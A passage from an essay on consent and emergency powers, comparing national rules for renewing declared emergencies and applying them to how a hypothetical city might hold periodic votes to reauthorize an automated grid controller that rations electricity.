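He also thought that Jefferson's principle had unacceptable consequences. If silence never counts as agreement, someone who comes of age this morning isn't bound by any existing law, or even by majority rule, until she expressly agrees to it. Madison concluded that a society has to rely on tacit consent to some extent. This is a good reply to anyone who wants every law to have everyone's express agreement, but a city could still require fresh agreement for a few unusually dangerous powers.

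Jefferson's calculation gives a much shorter period for a city, because people move away as well as die. Suppose that 8% of residents leave or die each year, that newcomers replace them, and that yes and no voters go at the same rate. After *t* years, the people who originally voted yes make up this share of the city:

0.68 × 0.92^*t*

The share of residents who have agreed to the controller falls below half after about 3.7 years. Many newcomers may also like it, but nobody has asked them. If the city wants to keep saying that most residents have agreed, it should hold another vote within about three years.

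### Who has to act

The United States' record with emergency powers shows that an expiry date isn't enough. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a national emergency ends automatically after a year unless the president, who holds the powers, publishes a notice continuing it.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and July 2025. The president continued 44 of them in the twelve months to June 2026. By then, 24 of the 44 were more than ten years old, and 13 had passed Jefferson's limit of nineteen years. Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026) reports that in September the president renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 2001.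 The oldest emergency dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Its latest renewal appears in the Congressional Record for a day in November when the House of Representatives met for two minutes (Bureaucracy Times, *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook*, 2026).

Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. So 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going if the president supports it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. The Brennan Center's list shows only one emergency that Congress ended, the one on COVID-19, which it ended in 2023.

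These numbers make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Most of the 44 emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, which Congress may be happy to leave in place. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes that before 2019 presidents declared only five emergencies for other purposes, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. The automatic limit also seems to have ended a few emergencies that nobody renewed, including one on swine flu. But if Congress does nothing about an emergency for twenty years, we can't tell whether it approves.

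The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a much stricter system in 2004. After a terrorist attack, the government could use emergency powers without the legislature's approval for a week or two at most. To keep them, it would need a majority vote in the legislature, then 60% two months later, then 70%, and 80% after that. Because the government would have to persuade more and more of its opponents, it would have a reason to use its powers carefully. Ackerman expected that it could still win those votes if attacks continued.

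The table compares several rules for declared emergencies, including a proposal from the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

| Rule | If nobody acts | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, state of defence | It continues | Nothing, unless both houses vote to end it |
| United States | It ends after a year | A notice from the president |
| Cato Institute's proposal | It ends within about 20 days | Approval by Congress, repeated every year |
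| Poland | It ends after 90 days at most | One vote of the lower house, for up to 60 more days |
| South Africa | It ends after 21 days at most | A majority for up to three months, then 60% for each further extension |
| Ackerman's proposal | It ends after a week or two | A majority, then 60%, 70% and 80% |

The American and South African rules both set an expiry date for emergencies, but only the South African government needs anyone else's agreement to go past it. Even there, a party with two-thirds of the seats could renew an emergency by itself. Ackerman thought the Polish rule was too strict, because officials would be tempted to ignore a law that ended an emergency while the danger continued.

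The default can decide the result even if opinion stays the same. Suppose that 45% of the grid city's residents would vote to keep the controller, 35% would vote to remove it and 20% wouldn't vote, and that overriding the default takes more than half of all residents. Neither side has enough votes, so the controller stays if the default is to keep it and goes if the default is to remove it. If the city later says that residents "chose" to keep the controller, it should also say whether the vote was on removing it or renewing it.

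### Designing the vote on the controller

The city could authorize the controller, for three years at a time, to choose which districts lose power. Its authority would then lapse unless residents voted to renew it. This would meet Jefferson's objection, because the controller's authority would end rather than continue if the council failed to hold a vote. The manager who installed the controller shouldn't be able to extend its authority the way an American president can extend a national emergency.

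An expiry date has drawbacks. The manufacturer might spend less on maintenance in the third year, as Madison's point about property suggests. The controller's authority might also lapse by mistake. One of the American emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. That did little visible harm, but a grid that lost its controller in July because someone missed a deadline could be in serious trouble. The authority should therefore expire in autumn, when the city has months to prepare for the next heatwave.

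Ackerman's rising majorities would suit the controller as a whole poorly. A controller with steady support of 68% would pass when the required majority was 60% and fail when it rose to 70%. A third of the city could then force everyone else onto a system that the majority thought more dangerous. His rule is meant for powers that ought to disappear, whereas somebody will always have to ration electricity in a shortage. The rule would work better for a temporary fault. If the controller can't yet rotate cuts among all ten districts, the city could require a larger majority each year to keep using it without that feature.

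Residents also need a workable alternative to the controller before they vote, or they will have no more choice than Hume's man on the ship. Keeping 40 trained dispatchers at $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or $4 per resident. The dispatchers would need to run the grid for a few weeks every year to stay in practice, sometimes in hot weather, because a quiet week in April wouldn't test whether they could handle a heatwave. Having them run it during those weeks might be riskier than leaving the controller in charge.

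Even with good dispatchers, switching the controller off could kill people. Suppose independent engineers estimate that the chance of a collapse each summer is 1% under the controller and 3% under the dispatchers. If a collapse would kill 200 people, going back to dispatchers would kill four more people a summer on average, not counting deaths from planned cuts. Those people wouldn't have agreed to that either, and some of them would probably have voted to keep the controller. Withdrawing consent can therefore harm others, and a majority that votes no is as responsible for the risk as one that votes yes.

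The city can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what a no vote does. Dispatchers could take over the choice of districts while the controller continued to forecast demand and warn them of shortages. If the dispatchers failed a safety test, an independent regulator could extend the controller's authority once, for sixty days, and publish its reasons. This exception makes the vote less final, and a city that wanted to keep the controller might neglect the dispatchers so that they failed. The regulator should therefore also test them before the vote.

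Separate votes on the past cut and future use address the objection that agreeing to one isn't agreeing to the other. The results may be awkward. If 46% approve of the cut and 68% want to keep the controller, the city will keep using a system whose best-known decision most residents rejected. But those results would reflect what residents think, and would show that the city should change how the controller chooses districts. Fewer people may vote on the cut, since the vote can't undo it.

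Voters can judge either question only if someone other than the manager and the manufacturer keeps the raw meter readings and a copy of each version of the controller. This answers the objection that the evidence about the controller comes from the controller itself. Ackerman wanted opposition parties to hold a majority on the committees that oversee emergency powers, because they have a reason to look for mistakes. The city could likewise give the three districts a majority on the board that keeps the records. Its members might be too eager to find fault, so they should have to publish their evidence. The records would also need strong protection, since meter readings can show when people are away from home and details of the grid's weak points would help an attacker.

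Compensation should be the same whatever the result, because it is owed for last summer's losses, which a vote about the future doesn't change. Fixing it beforehand also keeps it from influencing the vote. Suppose the city paid $100 to each person who lost power, but only if the cut failed to win approval. After the taxes to fund these payments, rejection would leave each person in the three districts $70 better off and everyone else $30 worse off. If the city pays either way, the compensation gives neither group a reason to favor one result.

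Besides being expensive, compensation could make the city too reluctant to cut power the next time a brief outage might prevent the grid from collapsing. To limit that danger, the city could pay for ordinary losses from a fund it fills every year, so that the engineers don't have to think about its budget while the grid is failing.
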